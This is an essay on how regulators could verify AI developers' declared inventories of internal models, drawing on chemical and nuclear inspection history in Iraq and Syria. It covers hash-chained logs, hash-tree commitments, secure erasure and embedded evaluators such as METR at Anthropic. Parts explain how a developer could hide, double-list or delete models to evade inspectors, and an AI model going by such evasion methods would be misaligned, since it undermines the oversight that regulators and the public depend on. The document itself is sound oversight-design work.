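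If the regulator waited for two unrelated signs with the same error rates, about 84 percent of its challenges would be justified. But it would miss more than a third of the hidden models, since both signs would appear in only 64 percent of the quarters when a developer was hiding a model. One sign should therefore lead to a request for clarification and an order to preserve records, and two should normally lead to an inspection. A single sign could justify an inspection if it were as strong as an attack traced to an unlisted model.

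### Preserving evidence before inspectors arrive

A recent case in Syria shows why inspectors need to secure evidence before they travel. OPCW (2026) reports that its staff advised the Syrian authorities to keep some undeclared items at their original location, a military base, until the staff could visit. Poor security delayed the visit until late January 2026. The team found 14 large storage containers, but 75 undeclared cylinders were no longer there, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026), a transcript. The former government had run the weapons program and the new one was cooperating with the OPCW, so the case shows that evidence can disappear even when the host has no obvious reason to hide it.

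For AI, a regulator could issue a preservation order, which would legally require a developer to stop deleting or moving specified records as soon as it received the order. The developer would still be physically able to delete them, but even routine deletion could be a crime. Under existing US law, destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

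The order would need a time limit. If a training run saved a two-terabyte checkpoint every hour, keeping ten days of checkpoints would take 480 terabytes. A frontier developer could easily afford that much storage, but it could not afford an indefinite ban on deletion.

Tamper-evident logs would make it harder to ignore the order without leaving a trace. Each time someone copied, ran or deleted a model, the software would add an entry to the log and compute a new hash:

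hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the hash after the previous entry, and H is the hash function. Since each hash depends on the one before, changing an old entry changes every later hash. If the developer sent the latest hash to the regulator every hour, it could not secretly rewrite any entry more than an hour old.

Suppose a regulator issued an order at 9:00 and someone deleted an unlisted model at 9:05. Older log entries would still contain the model's hash and size. Inspectors could use them to prove that the developer had held a two-terabyte file missing from its inventory, though they could not recover the model itself. The log would not help if the developer ran the model on a separate system that recorded nothing.

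A practical timetable would have to be much faster than Article IX's:

1. The preservation order takes effect immediately.
2. Within an hour, the developer sends its latest log hash and a list of everything running on its chips.
3. Within two hours, inspectors can see current job and storage records at any listed site.
4. Within 24 hours, they can enter an unlisted site.
5. Within ten days, the developer explains any discrepancy in writing.

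Inspectors could meet the two-hour deadline only if they worked nearby or had secure remote access. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear facilities already have government inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. A few resident inspectors at the largest data centers would be expensive, but much cheaper than the data centers themselves.

### Filtering out malicious requests

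A state can request an inspection for political ends. Russia and Iran once proposed their own plan for inspections in Syria, but the OPCW's Executive Council voted it down. The Century Foundation, an American research institute, reports that Western diplomats were unsure of the plan's purpose but suspected it was meant to derail existing investigations or, if the Council rejected it, to discredit future ones.

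A company might abuse challenge inspections by demanding one just before a competitor releases a product. To guard against abuse, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the accusing country to give its reasons and lets the treaty's Executive Council stop a baseless request. After an inspection, the Council reviews whether the country abused its right to request one. If so, the Council can consider making that country pay some of the cost.

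An AI regulator could use most of these rules. It could reject a rival's complaint that contained no specific evidence, and charge the rival for an inspection if the rival knew its evidence was false. The convention also lets the accuser send an observer if the host agrees, but a rival company should not have that option. Inspectors should avoid interrupting training unless they have a particular reason, because even a short delay might greatly help a competitor.

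These filters would not solve the OPCW's larger problem, which is that nobody requests challenge inspections. New START avoided this problem by giving each side a yearly quota of inspections, which it could use without accusing the other of cheating. A regulator could likewise make three short-notice inspections of each developer every year, choosing two sites at random and one on the basis of evidence, without saying which was which. It would then be normal for an inspection to find nothing, and a developer could not assume from being inspected that an employee had reported it.

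An inspector who compared current job records with the inventory would have had a good chance of noticing the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked after the Hugging Face intrusion, because it still had some traffic. Such an inspection would be much less likely to find a small fine-tuned model on a separate server. Training it would take too few chip-hours to create a suspicious gap, and a handful of loyal researchers could use it without attracting attention, so the regulator would have no reason to send inspectors to that server.

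### Powers that exist now

Regulators already have some ways to question developers, though none was designed to check an inventory. The European Commission could ask a provider for a list of all its models and fine it for an incomplete answer. The AI Act also lets a panel of independent experts alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk, and an alert can lead to an evaluation. But the Commission has to know about a model before it can evaluate it, and developers may dispute whether the Act covers a model they never release. Huxiu notes that in serious cases the AI Office can restrict a model's availability to the European public. This would have no effect on a model that the public already cannot use.

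The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency wanted documents on incidents and safeguards, among other things, according to an October 2026 CBS News report, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC can also make executives testify under oath.

An FTC subpoena can cover an internal model, whether or not the company plans to release it, if the question is relevant to an investigation of unfair or deceptive practices. An executive asked to name every model involved in an incident would have to disclose any that the company had left off its declaration, or risk prosecution for lying. But if a company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, which can take months. The agency also can't use a subpoena to send engineers into a data center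 the same day.

State audits are less suitable for challenging a declaration because only Illinois will require them, and only once a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend additional audits after serious incidents and major releases. These would help if the auditor could ask about every model involved.

A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code, data and weights. But according to Kwon and Casper, officials would first have to know which companies to investigate, and the bill's enforcement provisions would apply only to systems released outside the company.

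| Power | Could it reach an undeclared model? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| EU request for information | Yes, if the Act covers the model and the question is broad enough | The Commission relies on the developer's answer |
| EU model evaluation | Only after the Commission learns of the model | Disputed coverage of unreleased models |
| FTC subpoena | Yes, if the model is relevant to a consumer protection investigation | Slow enforcement and no technical inspection |
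| Illinois audit (from 2028) | Possibly, if the auditor asks for records that mention it | Annual schedule and no duty to search for unlisted models |
| Proposed federal evaluation law | Only if officials already suspect the company | No enforcement against purely internal systems |

The existing power closest to a challenge inspection is a criminal search warrant. It lets investigators enter a building without notice and copy its disks, including files the company never declared. To get one, they need to convince a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime there. Leaving a model off an inventory is not currently a crime in itself, so investigators would need evidence of another offense, such as fraud or obstruction.

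## Protecting secrets and choosing inspectors

An investigator with a search warrant can copy a developer's disks, including the trade secrets on them. Routine inspections of an inventory would bring outsiders close to the same secrets several times a year, and the inventory itself is sensitive. Its parent field shows which models were used to train others, and the number of chips in each deployment shows where the company's research is heading. If three new entries in one quarter shared a parent and all had permission to run experiments, a competitor could guess what the company planned to build next. A thief could use the list of storage sites to find the models.

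Inspectors may disclose secrets, join a rival developer or work for an intelligence service, and attackers may try to steal from them what they can't steal from the developer. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluation group that has tested several developers' internal models, described two attacks on its own systems. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a large amount of METR's credit. In May, other attackers probed its servers and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group got anything sensitive, but it counts both incidents as near-misses.

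Honest and dishonest developers therefore both have good reason to show inspectors as little as possible. Arms control negotiators faced the same conflict between secrecy and inspection with chemical plants and nuclear warheads.

### Managed access

A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention could take inspectors into a drug company's laboratory or a military base that has nothing to do with chemical weapons. The convention therefore provides for managed access, a set of rules that let the host protect unrelated secrets while inspectors still answer their question. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to testing for listed chemicals. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all.

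In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look into a closed room from the doorway. But the convention doesn't define a reasonable effort, and no state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how a dispute over a covered item would be resolved.

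The IAEA has more practical experience, from plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges. The design of a centrifuge is a commercial and military secret, but inspectors need to see how pipes connect the machines, because an operator could rearrange the pipes to make uranium for bombs. In the early 1980s, several countries with centrifuge technology agreed with the IAEA that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls at two hours' notice, a limited number of times a year. That gives the operator time to cover sensitive parts but not to rearrange the pipes.

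Two hours' notice would be too long for AI unless a preservation order were in place. Most of the convention's measures have an equivalent in a data center. The developer could turn off screens that showed unrelated code and replace project names with aliases. Inspectors could choose storage systems at random and run a program on them that hashes every file above a certain size and lists only those that match no declared hash.

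Many of the unmatched files would be training data or logs. The developer would have to show that each was not a model, perhaps by showing the inspectors passages that they picked. An encrypted file would be like the covered tank, since it looks like random numbers whatever it contains. If the developer would neither decrypt it nor let an agreed program do so, the inspectorate should report the file as unresolved rather than assume it is harmless.

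### Information barriers

Inspecting warheads required a stricter method, because a radiation detector beside a warhead records a spectrum from which an expert could work out the warhead's materials and part of its design. An information barrier is a set of electronics that analyzes the spectrum and shows the inspector only the result, usually as a green or red light.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 under the Trilateral Initiative. The planned test would turn the light green only if the object contained plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was low enough for weapons use, and the mass exceeded an agreed minimum. No treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm a warhead.

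Both sides have reason to distrust the device. The host fears that it secretly stores the spectrum, while the inspectors fear that someone has rigged it to show green. The host could supply ten identical devices, and the inspectors could pick one to use and take the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one device, the inspectors have a 90 percent chance of taking it apart. If the host has rigged two or more, they are certain to take apart at least one of them.

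Inspectors still have to recognize a rigged device, and a modified chip can look just like an ordinary one. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Kütt and Glaser therefore built a radiation detector around a 1970s processor, the kind used in the Apple II. The processor's circuits are large enough to examine, and its makers had no reason to rig it to cheat on a future disarmament treaty.

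For AI, an information barrier could check, for example, whether the model on a group of chips is the declared one, or whether any training run has exceeded 10²⁶ operations. The secure system Cankaya proposes for re-running a developer's work would be such a barrier. Its hardware would be far more complicated than a 1970s processor, so rival governments would find it harder to trust. A national regulator, however, could require developers to accept its equipment.

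Even one-word answers leak information if there are enough of them. An inspector could ask whether a figure is in the upper or lower half of its possible range, then repeat the question for the remaining half. Ten such questions could narrow the figure to 1/1,024 (1/2¹⁰) of the original range. The parties should therefore fix the questions before inspections begin.

The value of a green light also depends on how well the test distinguishes the item from other things. Any sufficiently large lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass the Trilateral Initiative's test, whether or not it came from a warhead. Similarly, if a barrier confirmed only that a model had more than a trillion weights, inspectors would learn little about which model it was.

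### Committing to a list before showing it

Managed access and information barriers hide details of an item the inspectors already know about. Sometimes the host also wants to hide the list of items. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), Philippe, Glaser and Felten consider North Korea, which might refuse to hand over a full list of its nuclear sites at the start of negotiations because an enemy could use it to choose targets. They propose that the state commit to the full list at the start, in a form nobody else can read, and reveal the entries in stages as the talks progress. Inspectors would check each entry as it was revealed.

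A developer could do this for its models with a hash tree. Suppose its declaration has 1,024 entries:

1. The developer attaches a random number, called a salt, to each entry and computes a hash of the two together.
2. It joins the 1,024 hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512.
3. It repeats the pairing, leaving 256 hashes, then 128, and so on, until only one remains.
4. It publishes that last hash, called the root, which is 32 bytes long.

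To open one entry, the developer gives the inspector the entry, its salt and ten further hashes. The first hash covers the entry's neighbor, the second covers the neighboring pair, the third covers the neighboring group of four, and so on up to the tenth, which covers the other half of the list. The inspector hashes the entry with its salt, combines the result with each of the ten hashes in turn, and checks that the final value matches the published root. The ten hashes take up 320 bytes, and a list of about a million entries would need only 20 hashes.

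If the developer had changed one character of the entry after publishing the root, the calculation would produce a different value. No computer could feasibly find a false entry that led to the same root. The developer is therefore committed to all 1,024 entries, although the inspector has seen only one.

Without the salt, the inspector could work out the contents of the neighboring entry, which is still closed, because one of the ten hashes is that entry's hash. Suppose an entry stated only the model's deployment categories, the number of chips to the nearest thousand, and a starting date within the past year. With 31 possible combinations of the five categories, 100 possible chip counts and 365 dates, there would be about 1.1 million possible entries. An ordinary laptop could hash them all in a few seconds and find the one that matched.

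A random 32-byte salt has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, too many to try. Every entry needs its own salt, since opening an entry reveals its salt. The developer should also choose new salts for each declaration, or outsiders could see which entries hadn't changed since the last one.

A full entry would be harder to guess because it includes the hash of the weights, but a thief or a licensee with a copy of the model could compute that hash. A developer may also want to disclose one field, such as the deployment category, and keep the rest hidden. It could do this by committing to each field separately, with a different salt for each.

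The commitment prevents the developer from rewriting its list, but it cannot prove that the list is complete. A developer with 15 finished models could commit to 14 of them, and all 14 would open correctly. If inspectors later found the fifteenth, along with logs that predated the commitment, the developer would have no valid entry to open for it and could not add one. Philippe, Glaser and Felten therefore rely on inspections to test completeness as well as correctness.

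A dishonest developer could also enter the same model twice, once as "under test" and once as "acting autonomously in research," and later open whichever entry suited what the inspectors had found. A rule that each model may appear only once would forbid this, but somebody would have to see the whole list to enforce it. In a national scheme, the regulator could open every entry at once while foreign governments saw only the root. If a foreign government later gained the right to see some entries, it could confirm that they came from the list the regulator had received.

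### METR inside Anthropic

The closest trial of such arrangements at an AI company has relied on trusted people instead of cryptography. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. Outsiders who work inside a developer on these terms are called embedded evaluators. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information," is commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see this material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

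Anthropic gave METR's six-member team company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), adds that the six can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

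In November METR published the first large result of its work inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work ran from August 12, two months before the announcement, to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held some 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI.

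Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their data included scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the data also included the dates when models became available to most Anthropic employees. If the company never releases a model, outsiders have no other way to learn when its widespread internal deployment began, so an inventory declaration ought to include that date.

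Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

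METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its overall estimate and the benchmark trend behind it. Benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

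The table works somewhat like the rule on covered equipment at a chemical plant, because it shows readers where evidence is hidden. But an inspector at a plant can ask the host to lift part of a cover, whereas a reader of METR's assessment has to take the hidden evidence on trust. METR wrote that readers were relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

Code names let people discuss an unreleased model without revealing much about it. METR (2026) sorts its confidential information into six levels. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about a nonpublic model, and they refer to it by a code name. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model as "Model 2" and said it had no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

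A public inventory could also use code names, as long as the developer never reassigned a name to a different model. If the developer published a salted hash of each model's weights next to its name, an inspector could later confirm that "Model 2" was still the same file.

The terms of METR's work varied during the autumn of 2026. For its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary that Anthropic could review and edit. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that predated the October announcement.

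| METR publication | Anthropic's rights over the text | What METR disclosed about their use |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 1 | Review and edit | METR approved the final text |
| Review of the misalignment section, October 20 | Veto publication and redact any part | No redactions, and minor changes after feedback |
| Assessment of acceleration, November 5 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

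The October review had no redactions, although Anthropic could have blocked it altogether. It was based only on an internal report, without the wide access given for the November assessment. Inspectors who see more secrets will probably have to leave more out of their reports, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a developer has been.

### The case for embedded evaluators, and the criticism

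Access has already let METR see what the public could not, which is how close Anthropic's estimate of its AI research speedup was to 2. In its public August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that in the private version, the central estimate was just below two and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

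In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anyone checking an inventory would benefit from being able to compare a company's published and internal documents, as METR could.

Embedded evaluators can also see models earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion, since it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the incident supports the argument, because a tester who waited for a release would never have seen OpenAI's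 research model.

Critics can point first to social ties, because evaluators and developers hire from the same small field. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review the member's work. It also says it took no payment from Anthropic, although the company supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

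METR's record provides some reassurance about its independence. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from an earlier set of models was very low, but found that the company's evidence did not establish this. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as negative. METR has other money too, having announced in August about $71 million in funding commitments over six months. It can afford to lose a client, though it would find it harder to do without access to the models it exists to study.

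The size of the team is a more practical limit. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked for 11 weeks, or about half a year of one person's labor. That was enough for interviews and data analysis, but an inspectorate would need many more people to check storage and job records at several data centers. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face. More evaluators could check more, but each one increases the number of people who know the company's secrets.

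Anthropic's control over access is the most serious weakness for verifying an inventory. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between improving capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

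An inspector looking for undeclared models would need much the same computing records. If a developer can withdraw those records during an inspection, its compute account cannot support a claim that it has declared every model. Control over access can also put pressure on reviewers, and METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster. This concern is fair, since helping them do so would be a bad outcome for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. But it is a stronger reason to withhold evidence from the public than from an inspector who is bound to secrecy.

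A legal right of access would keep developers from revoking it at will. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation on frontier AI. Such a law would have to specify which records evaluators can see. Otherwise a developer could let them into the building and still withhold its scheduling logs.

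### What spying did to the inspections in Iraq

Developers' fear of spies has a well-documented precedent. In 1991 the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had few resources of its own, so it depended on governments to lend it staff, equipment and intelligence.

In *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (1999), a Washington Post article, Gellman reported that American intelligence services had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in the inspection teams for three years, and had used them to listen to the Iraqi military without telling UNSCOM, the UN inspection agency. The Iraqi security organizations that UNSCOM suspected of hiding weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so an intercepted conversation could help an inspector or someone planning to attack him.

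Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and these reports showed the accusation was partly true. UNSCOM's staff had already left the country in December 1998, just before an American and British bombing campaign, and Iraq never let them return. The bombing and the split in the Security Council over Iraq would have made their return difficult in any case. But the spying gave Iraq a respectable reason to refuse and made UNSCOM hard for its supporters to defend.

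The Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees, not staff on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that they get no secrets from the inspections in exchange. Inspectors did not get back into Iraq until November 2002.

An inspector who stole a model's weights from an AI developer could do much more damage than one with a hidden radio. Blix's rule that intelligence agencies get nothing back for the information they pass on would be worth copying. Inspectors should also leave their own devices outside and work on machines that the developer has examined and that have no outside connection. The developer could check inspectors' notes for secrets before they leave, but an independent referee should be able to settle disputes, because the developer might otherwise remove evidence of a violation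 and call it a trade secret.

These rules would protect the host from the inspectors but would not make a biased inspectorate fair. A government might trust its own regulator's staff but see the same people as foreign agents if they worked for another government.

### Who should inspect

No single inspector would satisfy everyone who has an interest in a developer's inventory. The table compares four candidates.

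| Inspector | Main advantage | Main weakness | Who would have most reason to believe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private auditor | Technical staff and experience with confidentiality agreements | The developer may choose, pay and replace it | The company's board, investors and customers |
| National regulator | Power to demand records and punish refusal | May favor a national company or share secrets with its own intelligence services | The public at home |
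| Rival developer | Expertise and a strong motive to find omissions | An equally strong motive to copy secrets | Only the rival itself |
| International body | Governments that distrust one another share control of it | Needs the host country's consent and may struggle to hire experts | Foreign governments |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance, which help to show what different inspections could achieve. METR's work at Anthropic probably belongs near the lower end, because Anthropic supplied the private data and could refuse requests.

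A private auditor chosen by the developer would have trouble getting much higher. A regulator could, since it can compel the developer and other companies to produce records. It could also appoint the auditors and pay them from a fee on all frontier developers, so that an auditor who found an undeclared model would not risk losing a customer.

To reach the highest level, a regulator or an international body would need both legal authority and measuring devices that its inspectors trusted. Until such devices exist, even an inspector with every legal power could do little more than confirm that several independent sets of records agreed. An international body would have the harder task, because it could not prosecute an executive for lying.

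Rivals considering restraint have a good claim to some assurance, but letting them inspect one another could breach competition law as well as enable theft. Section 1 of the Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibit agreements between companies that restrict competition, and sharing sensitive information can count as such an agreement. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the US Supreme Court ruled against box manufacturers that had given one another their latest prices on request. Competitors that saw one another's inventories of unreleased models would learn about future products, which may matter more in this industry than current prices.

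Companies that each report to a regulator because the law requires it have made no agreement with one another. The antitrust risk arises when the information reaches competitors. American antitrust agencies used to describe conditions under which health care providers could safely share data on prices and wages. An outside party had to collect the data, the data had to be more than three months old, and each figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, so it no longer protects anyone, but it shows what kind of sharing they once considered low-risk.

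Frontier AI would fit those conditions badly. There are few leading developers, so even a total can reveal too much. If three companies held 45 internal models in total, one that held 15 would know that the other two had 30 between them. Data more than three months old would also be of little use to a company deciding whether to hold back today.

A regulator could instead give all the developers the same yes-or-no answer to a question fixed in advance, such as whether every declared training run was below an agreed limit. Each company could publish the root of its hash tree on the same day, so that none could change its list after hearing the answer. Rivals would not learn how many models a company had or what they were called. The companies would still have to trust the regulator, and if they had agreed on the limit among themselves, they might need a law or an exemption to make that agreement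 legal.

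## How declaration regimes broke down

Even trustworthy inspectors with legal authority can be unable to tell whether a declaration is true. Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed weapons it had hidden. Syria kept amending its declaration without completing it. Iran cut off the monitoring that kept its records up to date, and Russia stopped taking part in New START. An inventory of AI models could fail in any of these ways.

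### Iraq's undocumented destruction

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave Iraq 15 days to declare all its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges over 150 kilometers. Iraq declared some chemical weapons and missiles that April but denied having biological weapons. That summer it secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had not declared, although the Council had required inspectors to oversee any destruction.

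In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had held 89 undeclared missiles, along with undeclared chemical weapons, and said it had destroyed most of them the year before. It had few records to support this, so UNSCOM, the UN inspection commission, had to work out what had happened from the remains in the ground.

UNSCOM eventually accounted for all but two of the 819 missiles that Soviet records showed had been delivered to Iraq, because their engines and other parts had survived. It could not verify Iraq's account of its anthrax. Iraq later said that it had made about 8,500 liters and destroyed all of it in 1991, but the inspectors could not measure how much had gone into the soil, and they suspected that Iraq had made more than it admitted.

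In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. A month earlier, Iraq had admitted to making biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. After Kamel left, Iraqi officials led inspectors to a chicken farm where they found more than half a million pages of documents. Iraq blamed Kamel for hiding the documents and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents.

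Kamel also told the inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. This claim was harder to believe because his defection had just exposed Iraq's years of lying.

The Security Council demanded a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" from Iraq in November 2002, and Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages on December 7. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Council in January 2003 that most of it repeated earlier documents. He said Iraq had offered "no convincing evidence" that it had destroyed its anthrax. He also described an Iraqi air force document showing that Iraq had dropped 13,000 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988. Iraq had declared dropping 19,500, so 6,500 bombs, holding about 1,000 metric tons of chemical agent, were unaccounted for.

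Blix's inspectors made 731 inspections at 411 sites in less than four months and found no significant stocks of banned weapons and no sign that Iraq had restarted its programs. The United States and its allies invaded anyway in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched the country, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles and no credible sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and judged that Saddam had wanted Iran to remain unsure whether he still had such weapons.

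Iraq's main claim in 2002 was therefore largely true. However, The New York Times reported in 2014 that American troops had since found roughly 5,000 old chemical munitions, most of them badly corroded. Iraqi officials may not have known about many of these.

A short calculation helps to explain why so many inspections reassured so few people. Let h be the probability, before any search, that a hidden stock exists, and let m be the chance that one search misses it. After k independent searches find nothing, the probability that it exists is:

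P = h × mᵏ / (h × mᵏ + 1 − h)

Suppose each search has a 50 percent chance of missing a hidden stock if one exists. An observer who initially puts the probability of a hidden stock at 20 percent would lower it to about 1.5 percent after four searches find nothing. An observer who starts at 90 percent, because the declarer has lied repeatedly, would still be at 36 percent. More searches could lower both figures, though never to zero, but only if each search looks somewhere new or uses a different method.

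### Proving that a developer deleted a model

A developer that claims to have deleted a dangerous model would have the same difficulty proving it as Iraq had proving it had destroyed its weapons, but with less physical evidence for inspectors to examine. The proposed baseline entry for deleted models would record the claim without proving it.

Even deleting one copy takes some care. Ordinary deletion usually removes a file from the computer's directory and leaves the data on the disk until something else overwrites it. To confirm that the data is gone, an inspector could use what cryptographers call a proof of secure erasure:

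1. The inspector disconnects the storage system from every other machine.
2. The inspector fills its entire capacity with random data.
3. The inspector then picks a fresh random number and asks the system for a hash of that number combined with all the data.

An inspector could check for hidden models by filling a system with random data and having it compute a hash of that data. A 100-terabyte system that secretly kept a two-terabyte model would have room for only 98 terabytes of the data, so it could not compute the right hash. Random data cannot be compressed to make room. Filling the system over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 22 hours. The inspector would also have to know the system's true capacity, because a hidden extra disk would defeat the test.

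This clears one storage system. To deal with copies elsewhere, a developer could store weights only in encrypted form and keep the key in a secure device. Destroying the key would make every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten backups. But the chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and someone could copy the decrypted weights then, or copy the key. Inspectors would need evidence that neither had happened since training, and they could not collect it after the developer announced the deletion.

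It would often be better to keep the last copy of a model than to destroy it. The developer could store it under a joint seal, encrypted so that neither the developer nor the inspectorate could open it alone. OpenAI locked away the weights of its research model after the Hugging Face intrusion, which is closer to this than to deletion. Inspectors could later use the sealed copy to test whether a suspicious output came from that model, which would be much harder if nobody admitted to having the weights. The sealed copy would not prove that no others exist.

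An inspectorate can therefore reasonably certify that a developer erased a model from listed systems on a given day while inspectors watched, but it has no basis for certifying that the model no longer exists.

### Syria's amendments

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. Syria declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records the destruction of all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014 and of all 27 declared production facilities.

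Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons program was incomplete. In 2014 it added a facility for making ricin, a poison extracted from castor beans, and by 2021 it had amended the declaration 17 times. A government might file amendments because it has found honest mistakes, or because inspectors have evidence of something it left out. If it admits omissions only in the second case, it can reveal very little at a time and still appear to cooperate throughout. Inspectors cannot tell from an amendment alone whether more will follow.

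The OPCW's staff kept a list of unresolved issues, which grew to 26. By May 2026, 12 years after the assessment began, they had closed seven. At that rate, closing the remaining 19 would take more than 30 years.

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the places where it had made and stored the weapons used in three attacks in March 2017, declare all the chemical weapons it still had, and resolve every issue with its first declaration. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended several of its rights, including its vote.

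President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities invited inspectors in. The OPCW had information on more than 100 suspected locations beyond the 26 that Assad's government had declared. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 of them and thought Assad's government might have been required to declare at least four. They had also received 37 boxes of documents and interviewed former weapons scientists. Buried barrels at one location contained two chemical warfare agents.

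That month a team visited several undeclared sites in northern and central Syria and found dozens of undeclared munitions, including bombs and rockets. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. If the munitions predate Syria's 2013 declaration, that declaration was incomplete from the start.

Syria has resumed destroying its chemical weapons. In September the OPCW confirmed that Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). Syria's state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on November 26, verified by OPCW staff (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026). Two days earlier, the OPCW's director-general had praised the government's cooperation (Ibrahim,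 *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

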